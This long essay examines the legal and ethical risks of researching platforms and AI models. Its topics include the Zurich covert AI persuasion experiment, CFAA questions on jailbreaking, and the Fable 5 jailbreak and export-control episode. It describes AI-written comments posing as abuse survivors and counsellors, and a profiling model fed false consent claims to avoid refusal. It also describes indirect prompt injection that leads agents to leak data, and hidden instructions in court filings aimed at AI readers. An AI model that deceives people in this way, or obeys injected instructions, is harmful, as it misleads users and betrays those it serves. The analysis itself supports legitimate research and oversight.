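X Corp., which runs the platform formerly called Twitter, did go to court. In July 2023 it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had scraped posts from X for reports criticising the company for leaving hateful and false material online. X accused CCDH of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, as Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. Judge Charles Breyer of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

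In its CFAA claim, X alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to see X data held by Brandwatch, a company that analyses social media. The claim did not concern the scraping. Borrowing a login is much closer to passing a closed gate than breaking terms of service is. Breyer dismissed the claim because X had not pleaded the kind of loss that the statute requires, not because he found such access permitted. X had listed the cost of investigating what CCDH had done, which he held was not a technological harm. The ruling therefore protects researchers from company lawsuits but not from prosecution.

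The contract claim was a greater danger to researchers in general, because scraping did break X's terms. X asked for the advertising revenue it had lost when companies read the reports. In effect, it wanted compensation for damage to its reputation without having to prove, as it would in a defamation suit, that CCDH had published something false. The Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* records that the institute and three civil liberties groups had urged the court not to let companies use contracts in this way. Breyer agreed that X could not. A platform that sued only for the cost of the scraping, such as the load on its servers, would avoid this objection but could usually claim little.

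X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That court's decisions on loss conflict with each other, so the CFAA part of Breyer's decision is less secure than the free-speech part.

### The Zurich experiment

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes the poster's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used this system to measure how persuasive AI models are. AI developers and safety researchers worry about this capability because a persuasive model could be used for propaganda or fraud, or could manipulate the people who oversee it.

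According to the researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and assigned each at random to one of three conditions. AI models wrote sixteen replies to each post, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. A semi-automated account posted that reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, so that it would not arrive suspiciously fast. The researchers wrote that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

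| Condition | What the models used | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalisation | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community Aligned | The post, with a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Direct replies by ordinary members | 3% | 2–3% |

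The AI comments did three to six times as well as the average human reply, and the personalised ones did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. To personalise a reply, a model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed who the author was. This was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it made almost no difference to the results, which were statistically indistinguishable from those for generic replies.

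The headline figures also need caution. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts in the period they analysed but excluded those later deleted, leaving 478. People who delete their posts may differ from people who stay and award deltas. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals for the whole experiment of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. That rate, about 8%, is still well above the human baseline but less than half the rate in the draft's two best conditions. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, from the University of Melbourne, criticised the study for having no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Some of the accounts that awarded deltas may have been bots.

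Reports differ on the number of accounts because Reddit caught many of them early. The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21, so other members could no longer see their posts, and the team continued with the remaining 13, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). In the draft, the researchers stressed that no user had ever suggested that AI wrote the comments, and inferred that AI-powered bots could blend seamlessly into online communities. The bans undercut that conclusion, because Reddit's filters stopped most of the accounts even if users did not notice them. The filters may, however, have caught the accounts for behaving like spam rather than for sounding like AI.

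The comments often included invented personal details. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an AI model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators released and found that 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a veteran.

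### What the ethics committee had approved

The draft stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a university spokeswoman said that the committee had reviewed it in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and had made recommendations that were not legally binding. The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told no participants until they had collected the data, and r/changemyview had a rule against undisclosed AI comments.

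The forum's moderators, quoted in Search Engine Journal, also alleged that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting it again. If this is true, the committee never considered the profiling.

The researchers also misled the AI model that did the profiling. In instructions that 404 Media published in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told it that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. Presumably they wanted to prevent a refusal. This seems unlikely to have been an oversight, because whoever wrote the sentence had thought about consent and knew there was none.

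### Reddit's response and the outcome

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and asked to explain it to the forum. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, but The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that the researchers refused both. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers then publicly admitted breaking the rule on AI comments and apologised for it, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify "disobeying the rules".

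At first the university largely supported the researchers. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and would send "formal legal demands" to the university and the team. The researchers then decided not to publish. They made a fuller apology and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments of this kind.

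Lee did not say which law he meant. Breach of Reddit's user agreement would have been the obvious claim. A CFAA claim would have had to overcome *Sandvig*, because the false identities looked much like the accounts that Judge Bates had held were no crime. The shadow bans help Reddit's case a little, because the team carried on after losing most of its accounts, but a filter revokes permission much less clearly than a lawyer's letter. The NYU researchers had received such a letter, so they may have been more exposed under American computer-misuse law than the Zurich team, although the Zurich experiment was far worse ethically.

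### Consent, deception and harm

Every volunteer in the NYU study chose to install the extension and could remove it. The Zurich researchers did not ask permission from the people whose opinions they were trying to change or from the moderators, who later said they would have refused. *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), a Horizons interview with a research ethics specialist, compares the forum to a school, where a researcher has to ask the administration before approaching the pupils. The comparison is a good one because moderators enforce the rules that members rely on, even though they cannot consent on behalf of each member. These moderators had also cooperated with other academic studies.

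The NYU researchers did not deceive the people they studied, though if Clark is right, they tried to hide their extension from Facebook. The Zurich team argued that it had to deceive, because people who know they are talking to a machine or taking part in an experiment behave differently from people who meet a real propagandist. This is a serious argument for not labelling the comments as AI, but it does not justify letting the models pose as a rape survivor or a shelter worker. The researchers could have told the models not to invent personal histories, and since they checked each comment before posting it, they could also have discarded any that contained one.

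A more recent covert experiment was much milder. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users from two accounts, one of them openly presented as a bot. They also did not obtain informed consent, and planned to tell participants only through a public post when the study appeared. They automated a web browser to give the awards, because Reddit had withdrawn that function from outside software. But a user loses very little by receiving an unexpected award, even if he never learns why he got it.

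People disagree about how much harm the Zurich experiment did. The researchers pointed out that they posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that averaged 7,000, and nobody has identified anyone injured by a particular comment. However, someone who writes about sexual violence and gets a reply from a supposed fellow survivor has been misled about something that matters to them. The specialist in Horizons thought the trauma therapist persona alone probably ruled out classifying the study as low-risk. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, was more concerned about the forum as a whole and asked whether its members would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. The moderator Logan MacGregor told The Washington Post that he felt violated, although he thought the researchers had meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

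The experiment also harmed other researchers by making it easier for platforms to present projects like the Ad Observatory as threats to their users. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for the right to study technology companies, called the experiment unethical, partly because it undermined public trust in science, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Members of the public went much too far in their response. One of the Zurich researchers told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

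### Whether another method would have worked

The Zurich team could have learned much of what it wanted to know from people who had agreed to take part. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting anything. That method shows how convincing an argument looks to a reader, but not whether it would have changed the mind of the person who wrote the post.

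*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a stronger alternative. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people who had volunteered for online studies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation with either an AI or a human. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the share donated by 21 percentage points, compared with 7 for professional fundraisers.

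Hackenburg and colleagues could also do several things that were impossible on Reddit. They knew that their participants were human and compared them with a control group. They also contacted them again five to ten months later, when most of the AI's effect on opinions had worn off, whereas a delta shows only that somebody conceded a point that day. Finally, the researchers tested an explanation for the AI's advantage over the debaters by making it write as briefly and slowly as they did, which eliminated the advantage.

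Their method does not fully answer the Zurich team's objection. The participants were paid to have a conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, and people scrolling through a forum may give a stranger far less attention. So the evidence did not establish how persuasive AI is among people who are not expecting an experiment. That gap was much smaller than the one the Zurich team cited to justify breaking the rules, and the team's data, with its deleted posts and possible bots, was poorly suited to filling it.

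The NYU team, by contrast, had no good alternative in 2020. Only users could see the ads as Facebook delivered them, and the only other source of the data was Facebook itself. The extension was a fairly modest way to check on the company without relying on its own data.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to some of this information. Its Digital Services Act imposes special duties on very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. Article 39 requires them to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, including the main criteria for targeting each one. Article 40 gives researchers two other ways to get data from these services.

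The simpler one, in Article 40(12), covers data already publicly accessible on the platform, such as public posts and their share counts. Researchers apply to the company itself. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. They may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or fundamental rights. They do not have to work at a university, so a non-profit like CCDH can qualify.

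Article 40(4) opens up data that the public cannot see, and has been usable in practice since 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. Only researchers affiliated with a research organisation can use it, and they must also undertake to publish their results free of charge. It works in stages:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, explaining which data the project needs and how she will protect it.
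2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve her. For Meta, TikTok and X this is Ireland's media regulator. She may also apply through the regulator in her own country, which makes a first assessment.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request to provide the data by a set date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the ground that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

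Under the Act, a regulator now decides whether the research is legitimate, rather than the company under study, and the company's terms of service carry less weight. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly by prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it. In the American case, X had sued on the basis of much the same prohibition.

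A European version of the Ad Observatory could therefore obtain much of its data lawfully, although volunteers with a browser extension would still be useful for checking that the platform has supplied complete data. Article 40 would have helped the Zurich team much less. It could help researchers study AI-run accounts that a large platform has already discovered, but it does not authorise experiments on users. It applies to an AI chatbot only if the Commission has designated the service, and even then it gives researchers a right to receive data, not to test the model.

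## Testing AI models against their terms of service

Researchers have no legal right to test a chatbot, so they depend on its developer's terms, and the leading developers forbid most uninvited testing. It is less clear whether a researcher who jailbreaks a model through her own account also commits unauthorised access. No American court appears to have decided this, so the arguments have come mainly from legal scholars.

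### What the current terms say

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since 20 November, contain the plainest ban. They forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. They also allow customers to use OpenAI's models for research and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", within limits. The policies do not explain where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. Measuring how often ChatGPT answers medical questions correctly seems to be permitted, but measuring how often it gives dangerous advice may not be. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners, case by case.

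Anthropic's ban on bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic" is narrower than OpenAI's, because it does not cover a researcher who only records how Claude answers ordinary questions. But a separate clause forbids generating content for scams and phishing, so asking for a working phishing email breaks the policy even without a jailbreak.

Google prohibits "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" outside its own safety and bug testing programmes. Prompt injection means giving a model text that makes it disregard its instructions. X, whose terms cover both the social network and the chatbot Grok, added a similar ban that took effect on 15 January 2026. According to PiunikaWeb, the ban covers jailbreaking, prompt injection and "prompt engineering" intended to override safety controls, and X can terminate the accounts of people who break it. A researcher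 who tests Grok could therefore lose the account she uses to publicise her findings.

### Whether jailbreaking violates the CFAA

The most detailed analysis of how the CFAA applies to attacks on AI models is *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which predates ChatGPT. In its hypothetical case, a paying customer of an image-recognition service can send queries and see the answers, but knows nothing about the model's design or training data. She has agreed to terms based on Google's at the time, which banned reverse engineering, scraping and disrupting the service, among other things.

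They then asked whether each of eight kinds of attack would violate paragraph (a)(2)(C), on unauthorised access, or (a)(5)(A), on intentional damage. They gave two answers on unauthorised access because appeals courts still disagreed about it. One was for courts that required a person to get past a technological barrier, and the other was for courts that treated a breach of terms as enough.

| Attack | Unauthorised access, if the law requires a barrier | Unauthorised access, if a breach of terms is enough | Intentional damage |
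|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: altering a query to get the answer the attacker wants | No | No | No |
| Model inversion: working out sensitive features of the training data from the answers | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference: working out whether a particular record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing: building a copy of the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
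| Reprogramming: making the model do a task its maker did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning: corrupting the data used to train the model | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply chain: tampering with a model that other people download | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting flaws in the software around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading in *Van Buren*, and a year later it largely did. On that reading, an attack that only sends queries and studies the answers is not unauthorised access, although footnote 8 leaves some doubt about whether written rules can also limit access. The timing helped researchers, because developers' terms have become much stricter. In 2020, evasion was legally safe even under the broad reading because nothing in the sample terms prohibited it, but OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's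 terms would prohibit it now.

The 2020 analysis is less reassuring about the damage offence, which *Van Buren* did not concern. A jailbreak resembles evasion, because the user words a query to get a particular answer. It also resembles reprogramming, because the model does something its maker did not intend. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that evasion causes no damage, since it corrupts and deletes nothing, but that reprogramming impairs the system's integrity. It is hard to see why the two should differ, since both leave the model unchanged. Treating either as damage would make almost every successful jailbreak a damage offence.

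Data poisoning is a more realistic danger. OpenAI may train its models on customers' conversations unless they opt out. A researcher who deliberately feeds ChatGPT false material to see whether a later model absorbs it is trying to change the product for everyone, which looks much more like damage. Anyone who is only testing the model's answers can avoid suspicion of poisoning by opting out first.

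Once chatbots were in wide use, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar returned to the subject without their earlier co-author Bruce Schneier. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024) examines whether different types of prompt injection are legal under the CFAA. It starts from a complaint by 23 AI experts that nobody could be sure how the statute applied to services like ChatGPT.

The type of prompt injection matters a great deal under the court rulings since 2020. In a direct injection, the user types the text into a service that she has permission to use. In an indirect one, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email for another person's AI system to read and follow. The attacker may have no permission from the system's user and can make the system hand over private data. This is much closer to ordinary hacking, although Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that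 gaps in cybercrime law leave it uncovered. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing indirect injection only on their own agents and accounts.

The legal scholar Ido Kilovaty warned in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) that some forms of direct injection, too, may violate federal law. In his longer article *Hacking Generative AI*, he argues that an injection makes a model disregard its built-in content restrictions, which lets the user reach parts of the AI that the developer never opened to her. On this view she exceeds her authorised access, just as an employee does by opening a forbidden folder. Kilovaty would distinguish serious from trivial manipulation, so that prosecutors pursued only harmful and dangerous cases.

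The comparison with a folder is not very convincing for an ordinary refusal. A file exists before anyone opens it, but a model generates the forbidden answer on request, using the same program that would have generated the refusal. The lawyers Bush and Gray point out in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that language models process their operators' instructions and outside text together, with "no enforced boundary" between them, so it is difficult to say which gate the user passed. Selective prosecution would not solve the problem, because the offence would still cover trivial cases, such as persuading a chatbot to write a rude poem.

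Kilovaty's argument is stronger for some newer safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, uses classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them. Anthropic can adjust its safeguards for verified professionals, so what customers can obtain depends partly on who they are. In a post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that legitimate and harmful hacking differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Sorting customers this way starts to resemble Kerr's authentication gate. But a classifier examines the request rather than the customer's credentials, so a court that followed Kerr would probably side with the researcher.

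Her case would be weaker if she extracted existing information that the company had kept from her. OpenAI forbids attempts to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the working that it does not show to customers. Extracting it is closer to opening a closed folder than asking for a new answer would be. Companies differ in what they keep secret. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, and does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal them.

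Later decisions have not settled these questions. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes what appears to be the first American ruling to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. On 6 August 2026, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions in his court filings telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge relied on the rule that people must certify their filings in good faith and did not need computer-misuse law, so the case offers little guidance on authorisation.

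### A worked example in four steps

The example here is again the researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will write convincing scam emails. She is in California, the company has not authorised her work, and she goes further at each step. Her legal concerns include copyright and contract law, which *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) also covers, but the CFAA and the CMA are the statutes that could give her a criminal record for the access itself.

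| Step | Terms of service | CFAA | CMA, if the service or researcher is in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the model through her own account | Broken | Probably no offence | Arguable |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Broken again | Real risk, greatest after a personal letter | Probable offence if she understood the ban |
| Uses a borrowed key after the ban | Broken by her and the lender | Serious risk | Probable offence |
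| Deliberately opens another customer's data | Broken | Probable offence | Almost certain offence |

A researcher who breaks the terms of service while testing a model through her own account will probably lose the account. The company could also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to prove a loss, and a few hundred prompts cost it very little. Judge Breyer's ruling against X suggests that it could not simply claim damages for business it lost when she published her results. Her position is less certain under British law, because the Computer Misuse Act requires consent to the kind of access in question.

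Her greater risk at this stage may come from the output. If she sends the emails to strangers to see who responds, her test is no longer limited to the chatbot. Some material is also illegal whatever its source. OpenAI and Anthropic both report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, so nobody should test a model's safeguards against it by trying to make the model produce it.

**A new account after a ban.** Anthropic's rule against getting round a ban covers new accounts, existing accounts and access supplied by someone else. The breach of contract is no longer debatable, and the ban is evidence that she knew the company did not want her there. Whether the ban also counts as a revocation under *Power Ventures* depends partly on the wording of the notice. If Anthropic wrote that one account had broken a rule on spam, she can argue that she did not understand the company to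 have excluded her personally. If it named her project and told her to stop, she has almost no argument. Appealing the ban would be far better than opening another account.

**A borrowed key.** A colleague lends the banned researcher his API key, the string of characters a program sends to show which customer is using a service and who should pay. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials and holds them responsible for everything done through their accounts, so he may lose his account as well. If she had not been banned and they worked in the same laboratory, this would be a fairly ordinary breach of terms. After a ban it is much more serious, because the key lets her pass as a customer whom the company still accepts. The colleague's consent does not replace the company's, just as Facebook users' consent was not enough to authorise Power's access.

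Her position would be worse if she found a stranger's key in published code and used it without asking. She would have no permission from anyone, and the stranger would receive the bill. A key works like a password, so this would probably count as unauthorised access even on the narrowest reading of the CFAA. The owner's carelessness would not help her.

**Another customer's data.** While using the key, she discovers that she can open other customers' conversations, and she reads several to confirm the flaw. If she had instead asked the model questions and inferred from its answers that somebody's record was in the training data, the 2020 analysis suggests that she would not have bypassed any barrier. Retrieving a stored conversation is different because the information belongs to an identifiable person and the company never meant to give it to her. *hiQ* would give her only a weak defence.

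The company is no longer the only victim. It may be grateful for the bug report and decide not to complain, but it cannot forgive the researcher on behalf of a customer whose medical questions she has read. Under the CFAA her offence would normally be a misdemeanour. If she first glimpses a conversation by accident, she has not intentionally accessed it, but anything she opens afterwards counts as intentional access.

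### How companies have enforced their terms

In practice, developers have mostly enforced their terms by closing accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) says that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. It cites the case of Reid Southen, a film artist and one of its co-authors. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned him after he showed that it would produce close copies of scenes from well-known films. He opened another account to continue, and Midjourney banned that too. Southen had reached the second step of the worked example, but the company did no more than ban him.

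In April 2025 OpenAI briefly banned the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny is the best-known figure in the field, and banning someone with a large audience attracts attention that banning a graduate student would not. Less prominent researchers would be unwise to expect such a quick reinstatement.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers violations of every kind, and there is no reason to think that many of the users were researchers. But a company that bans thousands of accounts a day is unlikely to review each case individually and must rely heavily on automated detection, and a researcher testing whether a model will write a scam email looks just like a scammer asking for one.

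Jailbreakers have also lost places to compare results. Shortly before X's new terms took effect, Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, under its rule against interfering with the normal use of the site. PiunikaWeb saw signs of a coordinated effort by the major platforms, but the two events are not enough to establish one. The closure may have made jailbreaking techniques slightly harder for casual users to find, but it also made it harder for developers and researchers to see which were circulating.

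People still test live systems despite this. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Pliny posted an alleged bypass of its safeguards. Anthropic's terms required prior authorisation for such a test, and there is no sign that Pliny had it. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company responded to the claim itself, saying that the posted material gave no meaningful help with sophisticated cyberattacks. By then, a different bypass of the same model, found by a much larger company, was causing Anthropic far more trouble.

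### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers set so cautiously that they also blocked many harmless requests.

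Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Kahn (2026) noted in Fortune that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the model or when it first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Amazon had permission, though it may well have, since it was a partner in Anthropic's defensive programme.

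Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what followed. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday the officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving any details of the threat. Anthropic did not agree, and early that evening the government imposed export controls.

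The order barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, and made no exception for Anthropic's own employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

**The government's reasons.** The letter cited national security but, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, gave no specific details. Most of the reasoning became public through unnamed officials and sources. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported the main argument, that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable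 threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

The concern was reasonable in principle, because the two products shared one model and a complete bypass of Fable's safeguards would have given the public what Anthropic had reserved for a few trusted partners. The important question was whether Amazon had found a complete bypass or a small one.

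Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser on cybersecurity, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the report described a minor bypass, if any. The researchers had given the model code with known flaws, and the model had helped to fix them and test the fixes. Defenders do this every day, and in her view it was the most valuable thing an AI model could do for them. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. She also thought that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model less useful for defence.

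Evidence that Anthropic later published supports Moussouris's assessment of the severity. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it because the other models were sold publicly or free to download. Moussouris went too far in denying that there was any bypass, because Fable 5 had first refused the researchers' request and Anthropic treated the finding as a minor jailbreak.

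An unnamed source explained to Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". That did not answer any of her technical points.

**Stamos's objections.** Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed it. The signatories conceded that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that they were uniquely good. Withdrawing the models would therefore take a tool away from defenders while attackers still had the capability.

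Stamos also worried about precedent, because he thought the government had in effect decided that American models could not do defensive security research. Other experts feared that developers would remove useful abilities to avoid the same treatment. Senator Mark Warner accepted that restrictions on exporting AI models might sometimes be justified, but criticised the lack of a transparent process with consistent standards. This was perhaps the best objection, because it did not depend on who was right about Fable 5. Officials had to judge a technical report within about a day, with no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

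On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the group at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

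It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As Moussouris had predicted, the classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find out about it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, regardless of the other three factors. Given Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would probably have scored 0 or close to it.

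On the last factor, discoverability, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0, while one that is already public gets the full score. A researcher who publishes her method may therefore raise the official severity of the flaw she was warning about. The scale gives her a reason to report privately first, but it sets no date after which she may publish.

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Amazon had been able to take its report to the White House, and the programme at least gave outside researchers an official place to send theirs. They would still be wise to read the programme's rules before testing, because an invitation to submit a jailbreak does not necessarily authorise everything they might do to find one.

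## What legal risk does to researchers and their work

Companies seldom sue researchers, and AI developers usually only close the researchers' accounts. But a researcher who fears a lawsuit may drop a project before anyone threatens her, and few people will hear of it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. The best evidence of it comes from security researchers, who have worked under computer misuse laws for much longer than AI safety researchers have.

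### The Park and Thomas interviews

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers who had experienced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. Park and Thomas also spoke to eight lawyers and other professionals, who between them had supported thousands of researchers. Pisaniello and colleagues were summarising this study when they reported that contract law worried researchers most. The interviews took 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, another summary of the study, by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers.

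Park recruited volunteers through *Research on legal risk experiences*, a notice on disclose.io's online forum, where Park asked for "good experiences, bad experiences, and anything in between". Researchers qualified if they had ever had to think seriously about legal risk, even if nothing came of it. This broad invitation should have attracted some people whose worries proved groundless, but it would have missed those who never worried and probably many who had left the field. The study can therefore show how legal risk affects people's work, but not what share of researchers it affects. Some of the incidents must predate *Van Buren*, so they may reflect a danger that has since shrunk.

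Contract law came up most often because essential security research often risks breaching the terms of service. The CFAA was next, followed by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA, a US law that restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works), defamation, the CMA and fraud. Defamation becomes a concern when a researcher publishes a flaw that the company denies. A researcher can be accused of fraud if she hides her identity or gives false details, as Wilson and Mislove planned to do with their fictitious job seekers.

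The lower places in this ranking mean little, since the CMA may have come fifth only because fewer participants worked under British law. But contract law's prominence matters for reform, because a company could still threaten to sue over its terms even if Congress and Parliament rewrote both computer-misuse statutes.

### Abandoned projects and hidden flaws

Some participants had abandoned projects, suppressed results or avoided whole areas of research. One said of a cancelled presentation, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on despite the risk, often because they saw their research as a public service or felt a duty to report a dangerous flaw.

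A more worrying response was what Park and Thomas call stockpiling, in which researchers find security flaws and keep them secret for fear of legal consequences. The fear is reasonable because reporting a flaw can amount to a confession. EFF's *Coders' Rights Project* describes the dilemma of a researcher who inadvertently broke the law while finding a flaw. Reporting it may lead to a lawsuit or a criminal investigation, but the flaw may never be fixed if she stays silent. Someone who opened several other customers' chatbot conversations to confirm a bug would face the same choice.

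Stockpiled flaws also attract people who want to exploit them. Three participants said they had been offered large sums for the flaws they held and for their silence, sometimes by people they could not identify. One said they had considered selling, because the money would have changed their family's life, but had not done so.

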